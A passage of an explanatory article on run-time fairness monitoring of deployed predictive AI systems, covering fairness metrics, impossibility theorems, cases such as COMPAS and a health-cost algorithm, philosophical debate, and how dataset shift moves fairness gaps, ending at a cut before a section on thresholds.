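# Monitoring AI systems for fairness in production: why metrics from development may not hold in deployment

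## What it means to monitor fairness while a system is in use

Public agencies, lenders, employers and hospitals use AI systems to help decide whom to investigate, lend to, interview or treat. A system can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, or pick out one group far more often. Researchers measure such differences with fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how a system treats two or more groups, such as men and women or people of different nationalities. Run-time fairness monitoring means repeatedly measuring a fairness metric on the decisions a system makes or informs about real people once it is in use, a stage engineers call production or deployment.

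### Testing once and measuring repeatedly

Developers build a predictive model from past records and hold some of those records back as a test set, where most fairness testing happens. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the standard practice, in which a practitioner picks a metric, computes a single number on the test set and compares it with a fixed threshold. An audit is a more formal examination, sometimes by an outside party, but it also tends to give a result for only one date. According to Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, audits typically take place once, at launch, and two widely used fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model at a single point in time.

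Narla describes a hypothetical credit model that passes its audit. Six months later, the lender has retrained the model or begun to serve a different mix of regions. Overall accuracy, the figure on the business dashboard, holds steady, but the gap between groups grows past the level that would have blocked the launch. Nobody gets an alert because nobody is measuring the gap. Ordinary software monitoring would not help, since it tracks things like response times and error messages. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a machine learning system can stay online and return technically valid answers while its fairness deteriorates.

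A monitor also has less information than a tester. The tester has the whole dataset, including outcomes, and can recompute any metric. In deployment, decisions arrive one at a time, their outcomes come later or never, and next month's applicants may differ from last month's, sometimes because of the system's own earlier decisions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore distinguish fairness as a static property, which an evaluator checks once on a fixed dataset, from fairness as a run-time property. They define a monitor as a function that takes the sequence of outcomes so far and returns an interval that contains the fairness measure with high confidence. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that update their estimate after every observation.

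### Scores, thresholds and the four possible results

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to choose which applications to check for fraud. The model gives each application a score that rises with the estimated likelihood of fraud. The true outcome is whether the application was fraudulent. The office flags every application that scores above a threshold it sets. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also sends more honest people to an investigator.

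Comparing the flag with the true outcome leaves four possible results, which analysts lay out in a table known as a confusion matrix:

| | System flags | System does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Honest | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

"Positive" here means only that the system raised a flag. A flag is a burden in fraud detection, but in lending a positive prediction may help the applicant. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), for instance, uses repaying a loan as an example of a positive outcome. Anyone reading a fairness metric has to know whether a positive prediction helps or harms people before deciding which group is worse off.

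The usual metrics are all fractions calculated from the four counts, which the analyst works out separately for each group. The base rate, (TP + FN) / N, is the share of the N people in the group who truly have the outcome.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the system flags | (TP + FP) / N |
| True positive rate | Among people who have the outcome, the share the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
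| False positive rate | Among people who do not have the outcome, the share the system wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Positive predictive value | Among flagged people, the share correctly flagged | TP / (TP + FP) |
| False discovery rate | Among flagged people, the share wrongly flagged | FP / (TP + FP), or 1 minus the positive predictive value |

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value have the same numerator and are easy to confuse. The true positive rate is the share of people who committed fraud that the system caught, while the positive predictive value is the share of people the system flagged who had committed fraud.

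A fairness definition requires one or more of these measures to be equal across groups. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. In symbols, with A for the group and Ŷ = 1 for a flag:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

This definition makes no reference to the true outcome, so an office can check it on the day it makes the decisions. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, does need the outcome Y, because it requires equal true positive rates:

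P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Their stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, which are measured among people with Y = 0. A system that predicted every outcome perfectly would satisfy both conditions, but it would fail statistical parity whenever the groups had different base rates.

Two further definitions start from the prediction and look at what happened afterwards. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, sets them out side by side. Predictive parity requires an equal positive predictive value. Calibration applies to the score itself, before any threshold. For every score value s, people with that score must have the outcome equally often, whatever their group:

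P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the flagged people in one group may have a different spread of scores from those in the other. Suppose a score of 7 means a 40% chance of fraud in both groups and a score of 9 means an 80% chance. If three quarters of group A's flagged applications score 7 and the rest score 9, half of its flags are correct. If the proportions are reversed in group B, 70% of its flags are correct.

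An earlier review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), found that the most common techniques for monitoring fairness were outcome parity (roughly, comparing selection rates) and performance parity (roughly, comparing error rates).

### Turning two rates into one gap

A monitor that tracks two or more groups must reduce their rates to a single number. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* describes two ways to do this for selection rates. The difference is the highest group's rate minus the lowest, so zero means parity. The ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest, so one means parity. Both calculations also work for any of the other measures.

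Researchers often treat a difference between groups below 0.1, or ten percentage points, as broadly acceptable. For ratios, the common limit is 0.8, which comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule. This guideline treats a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact. Narla applies both limits and describes them as conventions. US credit law, for example, does not adopt the four-fifths rule.

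The two limits can give opposite results on the same data. If a system selects 3% of one group and 2% of another, the difference is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. Selection rates of 60% and 49% pass that rule with a ratio of 0.82 but fail the difference limit because they are 11 points apart. When a system selects few people, a small difference in rates can still be a large relative disadvantage.

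Using the highest and lowest rates also hides which group has which rate. Narla instead chooses the two groups in advance and always divides their rates in the same order. In a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, a positive prediction is favourable, so a ratio below 0.8 is the warning sign. Predicting loan default reverses the direction, because a positive prediction is unfavourable and a ratio above 1 indicates disadvantage.

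### A development test that every metric passes

Suppose a test set contains 2,000 past applications, 1,000 from each of two groups. In each group, 200 applications were fraudulent, a base rate of 20%. For each group, the system has a true positive rate of 80%, so it flags 160 of the 200 fraudulent applications and misses 40. Its false positive rate is 10%, so it flags 80 of the 800 legitimate applications and clears the other 720.

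Each group has 240 flags, 160 of them correct and 80 wrong. The selection rate is 240 / 1,000, or 24%. The positive predictive value is 160 / 240, about 67%, and the false discovery rate is about 33%. Calibration also holds if we treat the flag as a score with only two values, because about 67% of flagged applications and 5% of unflagged ones (40 out of 760) are fraudulent in both groups. Every difference between the groups is zero and every ratio is one, so the system would have passed whichever metric the developers had chosen.

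The metrics agree because the two groups have the same base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. Those three rates determine the proportions in all four cells of the confusion matrix, so any metric computed from those cells is equal for both groups. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) gives a similar example about men and women who submit claims. Because men and women had the same base rate, calibrating the predictions across the two groups also brought the other statistical measures into line. When base rates differ, the metrics generally no longer agree, and Chouldechova proved that some of these fairness definitions then cannot be satisfied at the same time.

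A system that passes can still do harm. This one sends 80 honest people in each group to an investigator, and one flag in three is a mistake. Chouldechova argues that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so a tool can meet a given criterion and still do disproportionate harm, depending on how and where people use it. The result also may not hold for next year's applicants, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a welfare fraud model on live applications.

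### What a monitor must fix before it can report anything

In the test above, the developers made several choices by assembling the dataset, but an operator who monitors a system in use still has to make them. Naveed and colleagues put these choices into a first stage of monitoring, "Define", in which the operator selects metrics, a baseline for comparison and the thresholds that will count as a problem. They stress that the same metric value can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. For fairness, an operator has at least five things to decide.

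The operator first has to define the groups by deciding which characteristics matter, how finely to divide them, and how to find out who belongs to each group. The operator then has to choose which decision to count. The benefits office could count the model's flag, the caseworker's choice to open an investigation, or the refusal of a payment, and the gaps between groups may differ across the three. The operator has to define the outcome just as exactly. "Fraud" might mean that an investigator found an error, that the office demanded money back, or that a court convicted someone, and each takes a different amount of time to establish.

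The operator must then choose the metric, whether to compare groups by difference or ratio, and the reference value. A six-point gap may look small against a ten-point limit but alarming if a development test showed no gap.

The last choice is the window, the period or number of decisions over which to compute the metric. Cano and colleagues show that in a running average over all outcomes so far, the outcome at step t can move the average by at most 1/t, so the average responds slowly once the history is long. Suppose the office has flagged 24% of 10,000 applications from one group, and the rate then jumps to 34% for the next 1,000. The average since launch rises only to 24.9%, while the average over the latest 1,000 applications is 34%.

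### The state of monitoring practice

There is little evidence yet on how well monitors work in live use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring machine learning in production, 78 of which presented an approach or a tool. They found no formal evaluation for 45 of these, only an offline or controlled evaluation for 24, and an evaluation in live production for nine. These counts cover all kinds of monitoring, and fairness was among the properties that received comparatively little attention.

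The people who run such systems describe similar difficulties. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed monitoring practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, that March as NIST AI 800-4. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for a consortium that NIST convenes. They report over 250 participants in total, although the attendance they list for the three sessions adds up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and the papers by theme.

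Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring deployed AI are still "nascent". Their participants described several problems that affect the five choices above. They said it was often unclear what to monitor, asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. They also lacked reliable records of true outcomes, which the literature describes as often late, expensive or missing. Without those records, an operator can compute selection rates but not true positive rates or positive predictive values.

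The survey sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Fairness is not one of them, though a fairness monitor could fall under functionality, since it needs outcomes and baselines, or under compliance where discrimination law applies. Participants came closest to the subject under large-scale impacts, where they asked how to tell whether certain groups were suffering a disproportionate share of adverse events. Fairness may lack its own category partly because the survey focuses on generative AI, which produces text or images and often makes no single yes-or-no decision that can be counted. Because the method was to collect and sort opinions, the survey is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how many organisations monitor fairness or how well they do it.

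Its list of unsettled questions includes how often to monitor, who should do it and how monitoring relates to auditing. Another is which metrics and measurement methods from pre-deployment testing can stay the same after deployment and which need to change.

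## Why fairness definitions disagree, and how one can be wrong for its setting

The benefits office's system passed its development test on every metric, but the two groups in that test had the same base rate of fraud. Suppose 20% of group A's live applications are still fraudulent, but only 10% of group B's are. The system's error rates do not change in either group.

| Per 1,000 applications | Group A | Group B |
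|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 33% | 53% |

The system still meets equalized odds, but it now fails predictive parity by 20 percentage points because more than half of the people it flags in group B are honest. For statistical parity, it passes the usual limit on the difference in selection rates (seven points) but fails the usual limit on their ratio (0.71). Which group is worse off also depends on the metric, since group A has the higher selection rate and group B has the higher share of wrong flags.

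### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova traced the conflict to an identity that links the base rate to the other measures. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN people who have the outcome, so the number of true positives is

TP = TPR × pN

Rearranging the formula for the positive predictive value (PPV) gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. Substituting the two lines above gives

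FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10. For group B it is 0.111 × 1.125 × 0.8, which is also 0.10. Group B's first factor is smaller, so its second factor must be larger for its true and false positive rates to match group A's. A larger second factor means a lower positive predictive value.

The office could try to bring group B's false discovery rate down to 33%. If the system still caught 80 fraudulent applications there, it could wrongly flag only 40 people, or 4.4% of the group's 900 honest applicants. Honest applicants in group A would then be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B. The office could not reach 33% while keeping group B's false positive rate at 10%, because 90 wrong flags would require 180 correct ones and the group has only 100 fraudulent applications. To equalize selection rates, the office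 would have to flag 240 people in group B, at least 140 of them honest.

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics has the same structure. It concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which US courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, if the two groups had equal positive predictive values and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would have to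 be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. Their version of calibration is slightly stricter than the one given earlier. For example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 must have the outcome. They add two balance conditions, which are the score versions of equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The average score must be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not.

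A short calculation shows the conflict. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

If two groups have different values of p but the same x and y, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. This means everyone who has the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof applies to any way of producing the scores, including human judgment.

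Both theorems rule out exact equality on all of these measures at once when base rates differ and the system makes mistakes. (In the yes-or-no version, a system that never wrongly flags anyone can also satisfy all three conditions, even if it misses some fraud.) Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming very close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The size of the conflict therefore depends on how much the base rates differ. If group B's base rate were 19% instead of 10%, the same error rates would give it a false discovery rate of 35% against group A's 33%, a gap few operators would worry about.

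Neither theorem prevents an operator from improving several metrics at once. Suppose the system had initially worked worse for group B, catching 60% of fraud and wrongly flagging 15% of honest applicants, so that 69% of its flags in that group were wrong. Better data might then raise the share of fraud caught in group B to 80% and lower the share of honest applicants flagged to 10%. The gaps in the true and false positive rates would disappear, and the gap in the false discovery rate would shrink from 36 points to 20. Only the gap in selection rates would grow, from 4.5 points to 7.

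### When a metric does not fit the decision

The theorems show that an operator may have to choose a metric, but they don't help with the choice. Each common definition is misleading in some settings.

Statistical parity goes wrong when what the system is looking for is more common in one group than another. In a programme that screens 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, for example, 80 of the older patients and 20 of the younger ones might have a disease. A perfect test would refer those 100 people for treatment. If a clinic with 100 places took 50 from each group to achieve statistical parity, it would leave at least 30 ill older patients untreated and treat at least 30 healthy younger ones. The definition makes more sense where equal selection rates are themselves the aim. Chouldechova mentions employment and admissions, where law or policy may require them, but finds statistical parity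 hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Predictive parity has a long history in policing, where researchers compare hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband. A lower hit rate for one group may suggest that officers search its members on weaker evidence, but it can also occur when officers apply the same rule to everyone. Suppose they search every driver who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If the group A drivers above that threshold have a 60% chance on average and the group B drivers have a 30% chance, the hit rates will be 60% and 30%. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. It arises because a hit rate averages over everyone above the threshold, while a double standard would show up in how officers treat drivers close to it.

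Equal hit rates can also hide a double standard. Suppose officers require a 30% chance of carrying contraband before they search a driver from group A, but only 10% for group B. If all the group A drivers they search have a 40% chance, while half of those from group B have a 10% chance and half have 70%, both hit rates are 40%. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) used 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest police departments to show that hit rates can mislead in practice. It proposed the threshold test instead, which estimates how much evidence officers require before they search members of each group. As *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) explains, the test relies on a simplified model of how officers decide, so its accuracy depends on that model. The operator of an AI system has an advantage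 because the system's scores and threshold are on record, so the operator can check outcomes for people who scored just above the threshold.

Calibration has a different weakness. It only checks a score against the outcome someone chose to record. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm used predicted health care costs as a measure of illness. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost was "a very efficient way" to summarise a person's needs and was available in many datasets without any cleaning. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

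Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A score like this can be perfectly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness, so a monitor that compared scores with later spending would never detect the problem.

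Calibration can also coexist with deliberate discrimination. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, discusses a hypothetical bank that scores mortgage applicants by postcode alone. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default equally often, so the score is calibrated. But the bank chose to score by postcode to turn away Black applicants, who mostly live in poorer areas. Fleisher adds that ordinary machine learning often produces calibrated scores without any attempt at fairness. Passing a calibration test is therefore fairly weak evidence that a system is fair.

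Any fairness definition based on equality can be met by making people worse off. Suppose a cancer model has a true positive rate of 80% for men and 60% for women. Its developers could close the gap by finding more cancers in women, or by making the model worse for men until it found only 60% of theirs too. Both changes satisfy equal opportunity, but the second misses 20 more cancers for every 100 men who have the disease and helps no women. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many current fairness measures lead to it, and that researchers in the field do not do the measurement or reporting needed to justify it. A monitor should therefore report each group's rate next to the gap, so that anyone can see whether the gap closed because one group gained or because the other lost.

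### Does a fair system have to satisfy any of these metrics?

The philosopher Brian Hedden disagrees with one response to the theorems, which is that fairness is partly out of reach and operators must trade one kind of unfairness against another. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that most of the definitions were never requirements of fairness. A single case that is plainly fair but violates a definition is enough to show that the definition is not a requirement.

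In Hedden's example, people are randomly given weighted coins and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is correctly labelled with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

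| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores which room a person is in, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, yet it violates every statistical criterion he considers except calibration, ten of the eleven. Because the base rates are equal, the theorems do not explain these violations. They arise because Room A has clearer cases, with labels far from 0.5, so the algorithm makes fewer mistakes there. This is another example of infra-marginality, and here the algorithm plainly applies the same standard to both rooms.

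Hedden does not claim that the coins resemble COMPAS, and he accepts that violating one of these criteria may be some evidence of unfairness. His argument is about predictions, and he says that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. Run-time monitoring is mostly about decisions, so defending the prediction is not enough to show that the decision is fair. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

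Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden chose an unusual kind of prediction. Each label describes one coin, and tossing that coin many times would establish it. Nobody can do the same for a defendant or a patient. To estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers follow a thousand other 50-year-olds and assign the resulting rate to the patient. Viganò and colleagues think this matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. People judged on other people's records may therefore be owed something extra, such as equal error rates. On this view, Hedden's case shows that fairness does not require equal error rates for every kind of prediction, but leaves open whether it requires them for the kind that machine learning makes.

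Fleisher answers by changing the example so that the coins come from factory runs and each coin's label reflects how other coins from the same run have landed. The predictions now rest on data about other coins, and the case still seems fair. This does not fully meet the objection, because Viganò and colleagues object to judging a person by the conduct of other people.

Calibration also has counterexamples. In one from Fleisher, a city scores houses for lead paint risk and gives them all the maximum score, because removing lead is cheap and missing it could poison a child. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score means a higher risk for them and the system is not calibrated. But every home gets the treatment, so no one has grounds for complaint. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* makes a related argument about hiring. People do not usually think a lack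 of calibration there amounts to unfair bias, and the paper finds no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

Fleisher views all these criteria as evidence, and thinks its strength depends on what else people know about the system and its setting. This view suits monitoring better than treating any metric as a definition of fairness. A gap in false positive rates gives an operator a reason to investigate, and the cause may be a biased input, a flawed outcome measure, or just a group with more borderline cases.

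### What a review of clinical metrics recommends

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, is a systematic attempt to identify which fairness metrics are worth using in medicine. Matos and colleagues screened 820 records published between 2014 and 2024 and included 42 studies. They found 63 different metrics, only 19 of them designed explicitly for health care. Of the 63, 48 compare predictions with recorded outcomes and 33 depend on a decision threshold. Matos and colleagues suspect that convenience explains much of this pattern, and warn that thresholds are often arbitrary.

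They sorted the metrics into three levels: recommended under stated conditions, use with caution, and inadvisable. Several familiar ones landed in the middle. They advise caution with statistical parity, which they would use only where the groups do not differ in risk, and with equal opportunity and predictive parity. They call equalized odds inadvisable despite its popularity, because it is unclear how to combine two error rates into one number. Three kinds of metric earned a conditional recommendation:

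- Conditional statistical parity compares selection rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as having the same other illnesses.
- AUROC parity compares how well the model ranks patients in each group. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It should be reported alongside a calibration metric.
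- Subgroup net benefit weighs the cases a model finds against the false alarms it raises. It was the only metric in the review built around clinical usefulness.

The formula for net benefit uses the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the base rate:

Net benefit = TPR × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w

The weight w is the odds at the decision threshold. If doctors act on any risk above 10%, w is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, which means they will accept nine false alarms to find one case. If groups A and B from the start of this section were patients, net benefit would be 0.151 for group A and 0.070 for group B, even though the error rates are identical. Matos and colleagues expect a lower figure for a group with less disease, so the gap alone does not indicate unfairness. A more useful comparison is how much the model adds for each group over treating everyone. Treating everyone would give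 a net benefit of 0.111 in group A and zero in group B, so the model adds more for group B (0.070) than for group A (0.040), even though group B's net benefit is lower.

Matos and colleagues also question whether equality should be the goal. They argue for a minimum acceptable performance in every group, and point out that a gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical implications from one between 0.70 and 0.60. A minimum standard would remove the incentive to level down, but it would tolerate large gaps above the minimum. Their ratings of the metrics are qualitative judgments. They did not test the metrics on data, and they call for simulations and real-world studies to do so. They say that even subgroup net benefit, which they favour, needs more empirical evaluation.

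### Choosing a metric for a particular decision

A good first question is whether the decision burdens people or benefits them. When a flag leads to an investigation, honest people who are flagged have grounds for complaint. When a flag leads to treatment, the complaint comes from ill people the system misses, so the true positive rate is more relevant. Fleisher describes a case from the philosopher Clinton Castro in which a city offers free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men have a higher false positive rate than women, as they might in a tool used for detention, but the gap seems harmless here because a false positive leads to an offer of free counselling.

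Even when a flag imposes a burden, there are two ways to count wrongful flags. The false positive rate is an honest applicant's chance of being wrongly investigated, while the false discovery rate is the share of investigation letters that go to honest applicants. In the example above, the false positive rate is equal across the groups, but the false discovery rate differs by 20 percentage points. Amsterdam faced this kind of choice with its welfare fraud model.

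It also matters who is harmed by each kind of error, and how badly. Chouldechova shows that under a simple policy, where a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between two groups by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag delays a payment by 30 days and the false positive rates are 10% and 4.4%, honest applicants are delayed by an average of 3 days in one group and 1.3 in the other. Missed cases harm different people, who in criminal justice are the victims of later crimes. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Operators who accept a ratio like that will set a low threshold and wrongly flag more people, so it matters more how false positives are distributed.

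The city in the lead paint example could avoid the conflict between metrics because it had the money to treat every house. A care programme with a fixed number of places cannot admit everyone, and each patient it admits by mistake takes a place from someone who needed it. Equal opportunity then means that people who need the programme have the same chance of getting in, whatever their group. The benefits office has a similar limit if it can investigate only 300 of the 410 applications its system flags. Group A's flags are correct more often, but that is no reason to investigate all of them before any of group B's. The choice should depend on how likely fraud is in the next application on the list, and the office can't tell that from a group average.

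All of these comparisons except the selection rate assume that the recorded outcome can be trusted. Matos and colleagues address this assumption first in their decision diagram. If the records carry an existing inequity, they prefer metrics that do not use outcomes, and they suggest that such a metric might have exposed the problem Obermeyer and colleagues later found, before the algorithm went into use. The COMPAS follow-up data raise the same doubt because they recorded who was arrested again, which depends on policing as well as on crime. Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation*, give an example in which communities that get little cancer screening appear to have less cancer, so a model trained on those records would direct more screening to communities that are already well screened. Selection rates could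 draw attention to the imbalance, but they could not show how much cancer the records had missed. That would require measuring the disease in another way, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness.

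## How changes in people, thresholds and models move a fairness metric

A fairness gap measured in a development test is specific to the model, threshold and set of people tested, and it can change when any of them does, even if the metric stays the same. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a model's accuracy and its selection-rate disparity both depend on the data it is applied to.

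### How the data can change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) sorts these shifts by which part of the data changes. Here X is the features the model uses, such as income and age. As before, A is the group and Y is the true outcome.

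- Demographic shift is a change in P(A), the share of the population that belongs to each group.
- Label shift is a change in the base rate, P(Y), while people who have the outcome look the same as before, and so do people who don't. In symbols, P(X | Y, A) stays the same.
- Covariate shift is a change in P(X), as when an economic downturn lowers incomes, while people with the same features carry the same risk as before. Here P(Y | X, A) stays the same.
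- Concept shift is usually a change in P(Y | X, A), so that the same features now imply a different risk. A new treatment could do this to a model that predicts how an illness will progress.

Suppose a shift affects group B but not group A. Any measure that moves for group B then changes the gap between the groups. The table assumes that the model stays the same and that its scores matched the true risks at the start.

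| Change in group B | Selection rate | True and false positive rates | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Moves | Hold | Moves |
| Covariate shift | Moves | Move | Holds |
| Concept shift | Holds | Move | Moves |
| New threshold, same people | Moves | Move | Holds |

Label shift does not change the error rates, because each is a proportion of people with the same true outcome and does not depend on how many such people there are. Concept shift does not change the selection rate, because the system's flags depend only on features, so an office that tracked only selection rates would not detect it. The positive predictive value can change in every row. A demographic shift alone changes none of these measures, but it changes overall accuracy by changing each group's weight in the average.

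When a group's base rate changes, the distribution of scores among people with the same outcome usually changes too, contrary to what label shift assumes. If more people in a group are at high risk, more of those who never have the outcome will also score above the threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) illustrates this with simulated risk scores. At a fixed threshold, a higher base rate raised both the positive predictive value and the false positive rate, and the false positive rate was particularly sensitive.

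Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proposes a way to predict which performance measures will stay stable when the mix of patients changes. A prognostic model predicts a later effect from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol, so its calibration should stay stable while its error rates change. A diagnostic model infers a disease from the symptoms it causes, so its error rates should stay stable while its calibration changes. Van Amsterdam checked part of this against 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models. As expected, the ability to separate patients with and without the outcome varied more for prognostic models, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic, so the evidence is weak. Van Amsterdam also warns that if calibration and error rates both stay the same in a new setting, the patients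 there probably weren't very different, and the result shows little about how robust the model is.

According to Barrainkua and colleagues, several parts of the data change together in most real shifts. The table is therefore more useful for suggesting possible causes than for identifying the actual one.

### A false positive rate that rises while the model stays the same

In the benefits office's development test, the system wrongly flagged 10% of group B's 800 honest applicants. Suppose 80% of them had simple records, which the system wrongly flagged 5% of the time. The other 20% had complicated records, such as irregular pay from several jobs, which it wrongly flagged 30% of the time. The group's false positive rate was

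0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

A year later, half of group B's honest applicants have complicated records. The system treats each kind of record exactly as before, but the rate is now

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

The number of honest people it flags rises from 80 to 140. If nothing has changed in group A, a gap of 7.5 percentage points has opened between groups that had equal rates at launch. If the system still catches 160 of group B's 200 fraudulent applications, its selection rate there rises from 24% to 30%, and its false discovery rate from 33% to 47%. Equal opportunity still holds exactly, so an office that had chosen that metric would see no change at all. (This is not a pure covariate shift. The extra people with complicated records were all honest, so calibration suffers too.)

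A live model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports how many patients the hospital had to screen to find one true case, which is one divided by the positive predictive value. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population, and the figure jumped to 136. Among the original kind of patient, it was still only 22.

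An operator can test whether a change in mix explains a gap by weighting records so that both groups have the same mix. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. In the example, the office would give group A's complicated records more weight until they made up half of the group's honest applicants. If the system wrongly flags each kind of record at the same rate in both groups, group A's weighted rate is also 17.5% and the gap disappears.

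Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US Census Bureau survey data. Differences in features explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups for a model predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, but generally not for one predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

The method has a serious and acknowledged weakness. If the system does badly on irregular earnings because its developers had few such records to train on, the weighted gap would still be zero, even though better data could fix the problem. Explaining the gap also doesn't make it acceptable, since an honest applicant in group B is still more likely to be investigated.

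### Thresholds set on unrepresentative data

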